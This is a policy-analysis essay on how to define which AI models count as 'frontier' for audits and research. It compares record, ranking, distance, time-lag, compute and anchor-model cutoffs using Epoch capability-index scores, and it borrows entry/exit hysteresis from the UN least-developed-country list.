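C > the highest score of any model released earlier

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in two forms to detect whether AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. Several companies have differently worded danger thresholds for this, and the paper proposes a common one. A model would cross it by making AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.

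To measure the rate of progress, they have to decide which models belong in the series. One way to calculate the baseline trend is to use the whole industry's frontier models, and for that purpose a model is frontier if its ECI is higher than that of any model released before it. To judge a new model, they compare it with its predecessor from the same company. Here a model is frontier if it beats all of the company's own earlier models. The rate of improvement is the difference between the two scores divided by the time between the releases:

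rate = (C of the new model − C of its predecessor) / (time between them)

The record rule keeps cheaper models out of this calculation. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve days later. They score 155.0 and 152.2 on Epoch's index. If the series included both, Anthropic's models would appear to have become less capable.

Anterola and colleagues apply the test to Claude Mythos Preview, which scores 161 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The previous company record, Claude Opus 4.6 at 152, was less than three months old, so they go back one more record to Claude Opus 4.5, at 145. The gain of 16 points in 134 days is about 44 points a year. The baseline, which they take from Anthropic's models of 2024 and early 2025, is about 16 points a year. The ratio is about 2.7, well short of five times the baseline.

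Epoch also uses a record rule. It fits its trend lines to the models that were state of the art on release, but keeps separate records for reasoning and non-reasoning models. GPT-4.5 counts as a record in February 2025 because it beat every other non-reasoning model, but it would not qualify under an industry-wide rule because o1 had scored 5 points higher two months earlier.

The rule suits these uses, since a trend in the best score should follow the best models, but it is too sensitive to small differences to define the frontier for a law or an audit scheme. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 154.98 and missed the record at the time, 155.07, by far less than the uncertainty in either score. GPT-5 Pro set a record by 0.29 points. An industry-wide record rule would have excluded Claude Opus 5 on the day of its release, when it was one of the three best models in the world, because the slightly stronger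 Claude Fable 5 had come out six weeks earlier.

The per-company form, by contrast, can include models far below the state of the art. Mistral Medium 3.5 was the French company Mistral's best model when it came out in April 2026, but its score of 142.5 was 19 points below that of GPT-5.5 Pro, released five days earlier. The per-company form is still useful for measuring how fast one developer is improving.

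A record rule also needs to specify whether a model keeps its frontier status after another model beats its record. If it does, the 2023 version of GPT-4 is still a frontier model today, and if it does not, the set never has more than one member. This does not matter in a trend calculation, because a model's place in the series is permanent. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to date a model from when it became available inside the company, because a company could delay a release to avoid crossing their threshold. However, outsiders often cannot see that internal date.

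### Rankings and one model per developer

A top-n rule admits the n highest-scoring models:

rank of C ≤ n

Under a top-N rule, a stronger new model replaces the lowest-scoring model in the set. The size of the set is known in advance, which helps a research group that can afford to test only ten models. But the rule doesn't account for the gaps between scores. In Epoch's data of 1 September, a top four would have ended at a natural break, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1 and the next model more than 2 points lower. A top six would have included GPT-5.5 and excluded GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 0.1 points lower.

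A ranking also favors developers that release many versions. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 on the same day in July, and two of them were in the top five at the start of September. OpenAI had five of the top ten models, Anthropic had three, and Google and the Chinese company Moonshot had one each. A set chosen this way to describe the industry would mostly describe two companies.

To avoid this, a researcher can take only the best model from each developer:

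C = the highest score among the developer's own models

Sexton's informal list of frontier models for Third Way follows this pattern, with one model from each of seven companies. A new release replaces only its own developer's previous best, so no company can push a competitor's model off the list.

Used alone, the rule includes a model from every developer that has ever released one. Cerebras-GPT-13B, from March 2023, would still be on the list with a score of 82, because it is the only Cerebras model in Epoch's data. The rule also leaves out Claude Opus 5 because Anthropic has a higher-scoring model, even though Opus 5 outscores the best model of every other developer except OpenAI. The rule makes more sense combined with a cutoff. An analyst could first apply a distance or time-lag rule and then take each remaining developer's best model, which would suit a comparison of companies or countries.

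### The cutoffs on 3 September 2026

On the day GPT-6 Astra took the lead, the rules gave these cutoffs:

| Rule | Calculation | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed line at GPT-5's level | none | 150 |
| 12-month time lag (Forum) | best model of a year ago | just above 150 |
| Time lag of a year, taken as 14 points | 167 − 14 | 153 |
| Top five | fifth-highest score | 161.6 |
| 5-point distance | 167 − 5 | 162 |
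| Record, industry-wide | highest earlier score | just above 165 |
| Best model per developer | separate for each developer | no common cutoff |

The top-five figure counts the models in Epoch's table and the two later records. The record rule admits only Astra as a new entrant. The Forum's rule reaches 17 points below the leader, more than three times as far as the 5-point distance rule, so it produces a much larger set. The fixed line agrees with the Forum's rule on this date, but the two will soon diverge because the Forum's cutoff will pass 160 by the spring of 2027 while the fixed line stays at 150.

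Under the distance rule, a model can also lose its frontier status when the leading score rises, even if the model itself hasn't changed. On 1 September the leading score was 165, so the cutoff, set 5 points lower, was 160. GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1), Claude Opus 5 (161.6) and GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) were all above it. Two days later the cutoff was 162 and all three were below it, while Claude Fable 5 stayed above it by about half a point.

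These three models were as capable as they had been on 1 September. Anthropic had no control over the event that removed Claude Opus 5, which was less than six weeks old, whereas OpenAI removed two of its own models by releasing a better one. If frontier status carried legal duties, each developer's duties would depend partly on its competitors' release dates. A model could also lose its frontier status within a week of an audit starting.

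A relative definition is supposed to do this to some extent. But an audit or a security programme takes months, so a status that can disappear in two days is a poor basis for one.

### Separate cutoffs for entry and exit

One remedy, which engineers call hysteresis, is to make leaving the set harder than entering it. For example, a thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 does not switch constantly when the room is at 20.

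The United Nations has long used similar rules for its list of least developed countries, whose members get special trade terms and aid. It judges countries on income per person, an index of health and education, and an index of vulnerability to economic and environmental shocks. The UN Committee for Development Policy's *Handbook on the Least Developed Country Category* (2024) explains that the requirements for leaving the list are stricter than those for joining it, so that short-term fluctuations do not move countries in and out of the category.

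| | Entering the list | Leaving the list |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria a country must meet | all three | normally two of three |
| Level required | entry thresholds | exit thresholds, set higher |
| Reviews, held every three years | one | two in a row |
| When it takes effect | immediately | after a preparatory period, normally three years |

*The LDC category* (2021), a set of country profiles from the UN's economic and social department (UN DESA), gives the income thresholds for joining and leaving the list of least developed countries. In the 2021 review, a country met the entry criterion at $1,018 per person or less and the exit criterion at $1,222 or more, which is 20 percent higher. A country at $1,100 met neither, so its income gave no reason to change its status. A country can also leave on income alone, which in 2024 required $3,912 per person, about three times the ordinary exit level.

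*The 2024 triennial review of the list of least developed countries* (2024), by the same committee, reports that three countries that met the exit criteria in 2021 no longer did. Income in Zambia, one of the three, had fallen to $1,113, below the exit level of either year. If the rule had required one good review instead of two, Zambia could have started leaving the category just as its economy got worse.

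For AI models the directions are reversed, because a model enters at the top and leaves as others overtake it. A distance rule with two cutoffs could say:

enter if C ≥ L(t) − 5

leave if C < L(t) − 8

On 3 September 2026, the entry cutoff would have been 162 and the exit cutoff 159. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro would all have stayed in the set. A new model scoring 161 would not have entered.

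The gap helps keep score revisions from moving models in and out of the set. If new benchmark results lowered GPT-6 Astra's score from 167 to 166, the single 5-point cutoff would drop to 161 and the three models would come back in, perhaps only for a month. With separate cutoffs, they would never have left. The 3-point gap is wider than the largest revision Epoch has made so far to the models compared earlier, which was 2.5 points.

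The gap does less to offset the leader's steady advance. A poor country's income can fall and then recover, but a model that has dropped behind the frontier does not catch up again, because its successors are separate models. The wider exit distance therefore only postpones the exit. At 14 points a year, the extra 3 points delay it by about two and a half months. If the top score follows Epoch's trend line, the three models will leave in December 2026 instead of September.

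The UN's two reviews and its preparatory period would help more with this, if regulators shortened them. Three years between reviews would be far too long for AI models, since the top score would rise by about 42 points in that time at the current rate. A regulator could check the scores every quarter and remove a model only after two consecutive checks below the exit cutoff. Developers would then have at least three months between the first check below the cutoff and the end of their duties for that model.

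Separate cutoffs for entry and exit can be unfair, because two models with the same score can have different status. Claude Opus 5 could stay in the set at 161.6 while a competitor's new model with the same score is left out. This is easier to defend for countries, because a country already on the list has come to depend on the benefits. For AI models it partly defeats the purpose, because developers and regulators know least about the newest models, and the rule would exempt the new model and keep the old one. A regulator could correct this by also making entry easier, for example by admitting new models within 8 points of the leader and removing them only when they fall 11 points behind, but the set would then be larger.

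An exit rule can also be too slow. The UN Committee for Development Policy recommended removing Tuvalu from the list in 2012 and Kiribati in 2018, but the UN's Economic and Social Council has repeatedly put off considering the recommendations. By 2024 Tuvalu's income was $6,830 per person, more than five times the exit level, although it remained extremely exposed to climate change. The committee warned that the category loses credibility when countries stay on the list long after they have stopped resembling the other members.

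## What happens when the set is widened

A frontier set can grow because someone lowers the cutoff, or because the cutoff is a fixed number and models keep improving. Changing a distance rule from 5 points to 10 adds a group of models at once, and the regulator can review the list beforehand. With a fixed cutoff of 150, the set grows without any new decision each time another developer catches up with GPT-5. Both kinds of growth lead to dilution, in which the frontier set becomes less distinct as it takes in weaker or older models.

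### Lowering the cutoff on a single day

The table below applies five cutoffs to the models available on 3 September 2026. It combines Epoch AI's scores of 1 September with the two later records, 165 and GPT-6 Astra's 167. A record-setter is a model that had the highest score when it came out. A model has open weights if its developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it.

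| Cutoff | Models | Record-setters among them | Developers | Average distance from the leader | Age of the oldest model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points (162) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.2 points | 3 months | 0 |
| Within 8 points (159) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3.9 points | 4 months | 0 |
| Within 10 points (157) | 12 | 5 | 4 | 6.4 points | 6 months | 1 (8%) |
| Within 15 points (152) | 36 | 8 | 9 | 10.5 points | 9 months | 4 (11%) |
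| GPT-5's level (150) | 43 | 10 | 10 | 11.4 points | 13 months | 7 (16%) |

Epoch's labels for open weights stop in June 2026 and have gaps before then. The last column counts unlabelled models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai as open, on the assumption that these three Chinese companies published the weights, as they usually do. It counts Inkling-Small, from Thinking Machines, as closed.

The lowest cutoff admits 43 models, but only ten are record-setters, so counting only record-setters understates the effect of widening the set. Most of the others are cheaper versions or predecessors of a stronger model from the same company. The 43 models come from ten developers, each with one best model, so the other 33 are all weaker than another model in the set from the same developer.

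Models are also more crowded further down the scale. The top 5 points contain three models, the next 5 contain nine and the 5 after that contain 24. Widening the range from 5 points to 8 adds three models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had models in the set. Widening it from 10 to 15 adds five developers: xAI, Meta, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek.

The narrowest set has so few members that a small change in the leader's score can substantially change its membership. If Astra had scored 167.5, Claude Fable 5 would have missed the cutoff, leaving only two models in the set.

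The average distance shows how different a typical member is from the leader. Suppose Astra scores 50 percent on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1. A model 2.2 points behind, the average for the narrowest set, should score about 45 percent, and a model 11.4 points behind, the average for the widest set, should score about 24 percent. A researcher who tests a random member of the widest set will usually test a much weaker model than the best one available.

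Wider sets also include older models. Records do not last long. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, but Epoch AI finds that the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. A set that stays within 5 points of the leader therefore consists of recent models. The widest set still includes GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, eight records before the model at 165.

### How a fixed line ages

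The next table applies a fixed cutoff of 150 from August 2025, when only GPT-5 met it, to the end of August 2026. All scores are Epoch's as of 1 September 2026.

| Period | New models with a score | New models at 150 or above | Total in the set | Developers in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 6 | 1 (17%) | 1 | 1 |
| September to December 2025 | 17 | 5 (29%) | 6 | 2 |
| January to March 2026 | 17 | 7 (41%) | 13 | 4 |
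| April to June 2026 | 24 | 13 (54%) | 26 | 8 |
| July and August 2026 | 17 | 15 (88%) | 41 | 10 |

In July and August 2026, 15 of the 17 new models that Epoch AI scored were above the line. The exceptions were Inkling and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap model that Google designed for speed. Epoch concentrates on models that could plausibly be at the frontier, so the percentage among all new models must be lower. Even so, a regulator or researcher can learn very little about a model from a label that applies to so many.

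Totals counted at the time would have been slightly different, because the scores have since changed. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.94 in an edition that Epoch AI published in May 2026 and now scores 150.85. Claude Opus 4.5 is still outside the set at 149.97.

The set grew because more developers reached GPT-5's level and each then kept releasing models above it. The number of developers may level off, since only a limited number of companies can afford to compete, but the number of models will keep growing. Epoch scored 58 models from the first eight months of 2026, or about 87 a year. If releases continue at that pace and nearly all clear 150, the set will have around 130 models by September 2027.

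#### The same problem with compute thresholds

Fixed compute thresholds age in a similar way. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American laws. A notable model is state of the art, highly cited, widely used, very expensive to train or historically important. The first model Epoch estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025.

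Epoch started with the largest training run expected in each future year, which depends on investment, the price of computing hardware and the length of the run. It then assumed that other models would spread out below the largest one much as they had since 2010, estimated how many models developers would release, and counted those above the threshold. The projection has three scenarios:

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
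|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | about 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and more companies compete | about 80 | 528 |

The wide range comes mostly from uncertainty about investment and the number of competitors. But even in the conservative scenario, the set becomes about six times as large in three years.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses the same Epoch dataset and a similar method. It models how training compute will be distributed across future releases and counts the releases above each threshold. It estimates that between 103 and 306 foundation models will exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Because the two forecasts share much of their data, their agreement about rapid growth is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

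These figures are not directly comparable with the 43 models above an index score of 150. Epoch's compute projection counts training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, while the index scores them separately. The projection also leaves out many models that are not notable. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 met its notability criteria. Less powerful models are less likely to be notable, so the projection will miss more of them as the frontier moves further above the threshold.

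The projection also suggests that a moving threshold could limit how many models a regulator has to deal with. In the median scenario, a threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run would cover about 11 new notable models in 2030, even though 235 in total would be above 10^26 by then.

Replacing a fixed compute threshold with a fixed index cutoff would not prevent dilution.

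### How widening changes the statistics

Suppose a narrow set contains four frontier models, and three of them (75 percent) have published safety tests. Lowering the cutoff adds 16 models, of which only four have published tests. The share falls to 7 out of 20, or 35 percent, although no developer has changed its behaviour.

The size of the change follows from a short formula:

change in the share = (added models / all models in the wider set) × (share among the added models − share among the original models)

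Here the added models make up 80 percent of the wider set and their share is 50 percentage points lower than that of the original models, so the result falls by 40 points. The added models are usually older, weaker or from other developers, and any of these differences can go with different safety practices. If they resembled the original models, widening the set would not change the result.

A fixed threshold can be even more misleading, because the set of models above it changes from one year's report to the next. In another invented example, established developers' models are all above the threshold in both years, while newer developers' models cross it only in the second year.

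| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Established developers' models with published tests | 3 of 4 (75%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Newer developers' models with published tests | 1 of 8 (13%), all below the line | 3 of 12 (25%), all above the line |
| Models above the line with published tests | 3 of 4 (75%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

Both groups published tests for a larger share of their models than before. Yet a report on "frontier models" would show the overall share falling from 75 to 50 percent, and a reader would probably conclude that the industry had become more careless.

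The real index produces differences of this kind too. On 3 September 2026, no model within 5 or 8 points of the leader was Chinese. Chinese models made up 8 percent of those within 10 points, 17 percent of those within 15 and 21 percent of those above the line at 150. The share also depends on whether the researcher counts companies or models. Within 15 points, four of the nine developers were Chinese, but only six of the 36 models were. A researcher could reasonably report any of these numbers as China's share of frontier AI.

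Widening the set has less effect on statistics about the best models. The strongest Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 9.7 points behind Astra, and adding weaker models cannot change that figure. To interpret averages and percentages, however, a reader needs to know the cutoff and how many models each developer contributed.

### The burden on developers

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado argues that including too many models imposes a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk, because they have to write risk frameworks, pay for audits and file reports. She adds that a wide set blurs the distinction between frontier models and the much larger number of merely capable ones, which makes a law meant for exceptional cases less targeted. Her main evidence is Epoch's projection of how many models will pass 10^26 FLOP.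 No model on the market had passed that threshold when the Biden administration first used it in 2023, and she says lawmakers did not intend it to cover a couple of hundred models.

The burden of widening the set depends on whether the duties apply to each model or each company. Lowering the cutoff from 157 to 150 on 3 September would have added 31 models but only six developers. Eighteen of the 31 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot, which already had models in the set. A few more old models would add little to the burden on a company that must have one audit a year, but a duty to test and document every model separately would cost far more.

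Most of the six added companies, such as Meta and Alibaba, are large enough to afford a compliance department. Maldonado herself points out that California applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. A revenue threshold like this protects small developers even when the set is wide, so the compliance argument is strongest against laws without one.

Her point about dilution is harder to answer, because a revenue condition does not make the category any more distinct. A regulator with enough staff to examine ten models properly will either examine 43 superficially or have to choose among them by some other rule. That rule would then determine which models are examined properly, which was supposed to be the purpose of the frontier definition.

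Maldonado accepts that a set can also be too narrow and leave out risky models. She wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, develop and regularly update a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks. But she also wants the definition to identify "today's technological frontier", and these aims can conflict because a dangerous model stays dangerous after better ones overtake it. Her argument supports using a narrow set for work that concerns the newest models, but not ending safeguards on dangerous older ones.

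### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models are one of the best arguments for a wider set. The developer of a closed model can change its safeguards or withdraw it if somebody finds a serious problem. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people have copies and can remove the safeguards by training the model further. An examination can therefore keep an open-weight model out of circulation only if it happens before the weights are published.

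These models tend to trail the leader. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed models and 8 points below the top score (90 percent confidence interval 7 to 11 points). The gap was slightly wider than Epoch's October 2025 estimate of three months and about 7 points.

At 14 points a year, Epoch's four-month lag is worth only 4.7 points rather than 8, which would put the best open-weight models just inside a 5-point band. The lag is this short because Epoch measured it with a lenient test. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better than the best open-weight model. It refitted the index many times on resampled benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of those fits. When Epoch instead required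 the open-weight model's published score to be higher, the lag grew to six months, or about 7 points.

A 5-point band therefore leaves out open-weight models almost all the time. On Epoch's September scores, no open-weight model released in 2026 was within 5 points of the leader at release. Kimi K3 came closest, 5.15 points behind in July. The last to qualify was Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, which stayed within the band for twelve days, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

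Even a 10-point band included only one open-weight model on 3 September, Kimi K3, which would drop out if the leading score rose by another 0.4 points.

The true gap between open-weight and closed models may be larger than these scores suggest. Epoch cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers train more aggressively for the public ones. Closed developers also sometimes don't release their best models. The lag varies by field, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. If the gap is larger, a regulator who wants to cover open-weight models will need a band based on their published scores, but may be less worried about what they can do.

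By the time an open-weight model comes out, closed models of similar ability have usually been available for months, so evaluators have had time to find out what models at that level can do. If they found nothing dangerous, the open-weight model is less of a concern, and there is less reason to widen the set for this purpose. That reasoning doesn't apply if they did find something dangerous, because the closed model's safeguards may have been what kept it under control.

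A regulator could also use a wider band only for developers that intend to publish their weights. On 3 September, three models were within 5 points of the leader. A 12-point band for open-weight models would have added Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, for a total of five, while a 12-point band for everyone would have contained 22. The separate rule would put an extra burden on open developers, whose models outside researchers can study most freely, so it would be easier to justify if it required only a test before release rather than the full set of frontier obligations.

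### Whether the leading model still stands out

Some commentators think the best models are now so similar that the frontier hardly exists as a separate category. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, DeLong quotes the investor Paul Kedrosky's claim that the best model's lead over the 90th-percentile model has fallen from 26 percent to 6 percent. Kedrosky sees this as a sign of a maturing commodity market in which companies will compete mainly on price. If he is right, even a narrow band will soon contain models that are hard to tell apart.

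The next table gives the comparison in points because percentages depend on where Epoch put the scale's zero. It covers all the models released in each year and uses Epoch's September 2026 scores and the two later records.

| Models released in | Highest score | 90th percentile | Gap in points | Gap in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 126.2 | 118.2 | 8.0 | 6.7% |
| 2024 | 142.7 | 132.5 | 10.1 | 7.7% |
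| 2025 | 155.1 | 150.0 | 5.1 | 3.4% |
| 2026, to 3 September | 167 | 159.1 | 7.9 | 5.0% |

The gap was about 8 points in both 2023 and 2026, but it shrank from 6.7 to 5.0 percent because both scores were higher in 2026. If Epoch had set its scale 100 points lower, the premium for the same models would have fallen much more, from 44 to 13 percent, with the same gap in points.

None of these years comes close to Kedrosky's 26 percent. His early period may start before 2023, when there were few models and their scores were very uncertain. Taken at face value, his figures would still mean that the premium narrowed somewhat in points. A 26 percent premium for a model at GPT-4's level would be about 26 points, while 6 percent for a model at 162.5 would be about 9. The scores since 2023 show no such steady decline.

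They also show how quickly the gap can change. Without the two records from the first days of September, the figure for 2026 would be 3.9 points instead of 7.9. Someone who calculated it at the end of August would have found the field unusually close together, but a week later could have concluded the opposite.

Kedrosky has a better case when he compares the leader with the average model. That gap narrowed from 23 points among 2023 models to 15 among 2026 models. Some of the change, however, comes from which models Epoch has scored. The 2023 group includes many small models that were never meant to compete with GPT-4, such as StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, which scored 54. The weakest model in the 2026 group scored 142. Adding more small models from 2026 would lower that year's average and widen the gap.

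## How a cutoff can be justified

Whether a cutoff is good depends on its use. A researcher who wants to know how the best current models behave needs a small set of models close to the leader. A badly placed cutoff does little harm here, because she can publish results for two or three cutoffs and let readers compare them. A legislator has to pick one, and a company whose model scores above it may have to pay for audits or face penalties. That company can reasonably ask why the cutoff is 155 and not 157.

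There are several kinds of answer. Each needs its own evidence, and some suit a research sample much better than a legal duty.

### Anchoring to a known model

The simplest way to justify a cutoff is to pick a model that people agree is on the border and use its score. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) works this out in detail. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and the study proposes a way to identify them from benchmark results. The three wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

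The worked example uses 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge, with ten answer options per question), GPQA-diamond (questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour), MATH-level-5 (the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark) and HumanEval (programming). It combines the four results using principal components analysis, a standard technique for summarising many columns of numbers in fewer.

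Picture each model as a point with four coordinates, one for each benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the points form a stretched cloud. The analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, called the first principal component. A model's position along that direction becomes its score, which the study interprets as general capability. Before the calculation, each benchmark result x is put on a common footing by subtracting the benchmark's average, m, and dividing by its spread, s:

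score = sum over the benchmarks of w × (x − m) / s

The weight w expresses how much each benchmark contributes to the direction. Since w, m and s are all fixed once the analysis is done, a regulator can work out a new model's score by multiplying each result by a set number, adding the four products and subtracting 5.25:

| Benchmark | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 |
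| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 |

The formula uses results as fractions, so 73.5 percent is 0.735. An average model in the table scores zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because its results varied least between models, so a given improvement on it is more unusual. The underlying weights are almost equal, between 23 and 26 percent each. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect a plain average would give much the same ranking, and they suggest it as a simpler alternative that the public would understand more easily.

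For the cutoff they take GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which scores 0.99. These are some of the results:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score | At or above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 | yes |
| o1-preview | 81.3% | 71.7% | 73.0% | 95.1% | 2.79 | yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 | yes |
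| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 | yes |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 | yes |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 | no |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.4% | 44.4% | 37.7% | 81.1% | 0.49 | no |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 | no |

Nine of the 33 models reach the cutoff. Mistral Large would have reached it with another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond.

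DeepSeek-R1 comes 31st, although it was one of the strongest models in the world at the time, because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. The table also lists Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73.3 percent on MATH-level-5, slightly above o1-preview. That score is hard to believe, and it may be one of the few missing results that the study filled in with estimates. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the exercise a mock example with many known failures, and say that a real version would have to be much more rigorous. Still, a regulator who applied the formula mechanically would have exempted a leading model because of a faulty test setup.

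#### Who chooses the anchor

Hobbhahn and colleagues describe their choice of GPT-4o as arbitrary and suggest that OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference by July 2025. With o1-preview as the reference, only two of the 33 models would qualify instead of nine. They say the enforcement authority should choose the reference on legal, policy and risk grounds. Their method can identify which models are at least as capable as the reference, but it can't justify the choice of reference.

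Anchoring a cutoff to a particular model is most convincing when evaluators have studied that model closely. If they had found, for example, that it was the weakest model able to help with a serious cyberattack, a regulator would have a reason to examine every model at or above its level. General agreement that the model was frontier at the time is a weaker reason, though it may be good enough for a researcher.

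Anchors also go out of date. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the benchmarks and the cutoff every six months. They would drop a benchmark once the three best models are within one percentage point of its maximum, and they suspect that HumanEval had stopped separating the top models by May 2025. They would set the new cutoff between the least capable of the "most advanced" models and the most capable of the rest. This is circular, because a regulator who already knew which models were the most advanced would not need the cutoff.

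The full proposal adds two benchmarks of longer tasks in programming and machine learning. To save money, developers would start with the cheap tests. A model below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro would be exempt at once, and a model with low results on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 would be exempt at the second stage. The study gives its percentages only as illustrations. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect the damage to a model's reputation to discourage developers from lowering its scores on purpose, since the same benchmarks advertise the model to customers.

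The study acknowledges several other limits. The first component accounts for 69 percent of the variation in the results, and nobody has fully demonstrated what it measures. Earlier studies of this kind found anywhere from one to three main factors, depending on the models and benchmarks, which both change quickly. The ranking held up fairly well in the study's own preliminary checks. Most importantly, the study claims only to identify highly capable models and does not consider whether a score like this is suitable for deciding which models pose a systemic risk.

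### Looking for a gap

A regulator could also look for a wide gap in the scores and put the cutoff there. If the top five models scored far above the sixth, few people would object to a line between the fifth and sixth, and a small error in any score would not change which models count as frontier.

On 3 September 2026, the top six scores on the ECI were 167, 165, 162.5, 161.7, 161.6 and 161.1, and the seventh was below 159. The two most promising places for a cutoff are the 2.5-point gap between the second and third models and the gap of a little over 2 points between the sixth and seventh.

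Neither gap is clearly larger than the uncertainty of the scores. Claude Fable 5, the third model, had a 90 percent interval 6.4 points wide. If two models have intervals that wide and their errors are independent, the difference between them is uncertain by about 4.5 points in either direction. The real uncertainty may be somewhat lower, because part of the error is probably shared, as a mistake in the scale stretches both scores together. But a gap of just over 2 points would be convincing only if both intervals were narrower than about 3 points, and few new leading models have scores that precise.

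Gaps also appear by chance. The 43 models that scored between 150 and 167 were 0.4 points apart on average. If 43 scores were scattered at random over that range, the largest gap would average about 1.75 points. The actual scores thin out towards the top, so larger gaps are expected there even without a meaningful difference between the models on either side.

Some gaps between models' scores are real but can narrow quickly. For example, noise is unlikely to explain o1's six-point lead in December 2024, but DeepSeek-R1 halved that lead within weeks. A law that put its cutoff in the middle of that gap would have been well justified in December, but the justification would have been poor by February. Gaps are more useful to researchers, who need a defensible group of models on one date and can redraw the line for the next study.

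### How long a model stays new

The best argument for a time-lag rule is that developers and regulators know least about the newest models. Once models at a given level of ability have been available for a while, users and evaluators have had time to discover what those models can do and how they fail, so further scrutiny of models at that level reveals less.

To justify a particular lag, somebody would have to measure how soon evaluators or users first find serious abilities or faults at each new level of capability. If they made most discoveries within eight months and very few after that, a lag of eight months would have a basis. Brundage and colleagues present their twelve-month lag mainly as a convention for research and policy discussion, and do not derive it from such measurements. They chose it because it directs attention to what systems can do instead of how much computation went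 into them, and they acknowledge that time-based thresholds have problems.

One problem is that people learn about a model only if someone examines it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese system that outside evaluators had tested before its release. Some developers outside the leading group, such as Meta and xAI, had also cooperated with outside testing less consistently than OpenAI and Anthropic. A model from one of these companies could be out for a year without a serious examination. A better rule might count time from the first thorough evaluation instead of the release, which would also give developers a reason to allow an evaluation early.

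Models in use keep changing. A developer can add tools, adjust the software around the model or train it further, so an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. When that happens, the release date is a poor guide to how well anyone understands the current product.

A recent release date is also a poor reason to include a model whose abilities are not new. Inkling-Small came out in July 2026 with about the score GPT-5 had reached eleven months earlier. It might have faults of its own, but it was unlikely to have general abilities that evaluators had never seen. Unlike a release date, an index can show whether a new model has reached a new level of capability.

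### How many models a regulator can examine

A regulator could set the cutoff according to how many models its staff can examine. Suppose it employs 40 evaluators, and a proper examination takes five of them three months. Each examination then uses 15 of the 480 person-months available each year, so the regulator can examine 32 models a year. In July and August 2026, developers released 15 models with an ECI of at least 150, a rate of 90 a year. The regulator would have to raise the cutoff above 150 until only about a third of those models met it.

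Outside evaluators could not meet the demand if every frontier developer asked for the most demanding kind of audit at once. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people in the world work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. Among non-profit evaluators, METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was much larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

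An overlong list creates a queue for audits, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a threshold which creates too much demand may also encourage auditors to rush and do poor work. A developer with a superficial audit can then claim a clean result, which may leave the public worse off than if there had been no audit.

The regulator's capacity is the easiest ground to apply, because the regulator knows its own budget. But it isn't based on any property of the models. If parliament halved the budget, half the models would stop being "frontier" without becoming any safer or better understood. Companies that disliked audits could also narrow the law by lobbying for a smaller regulator.

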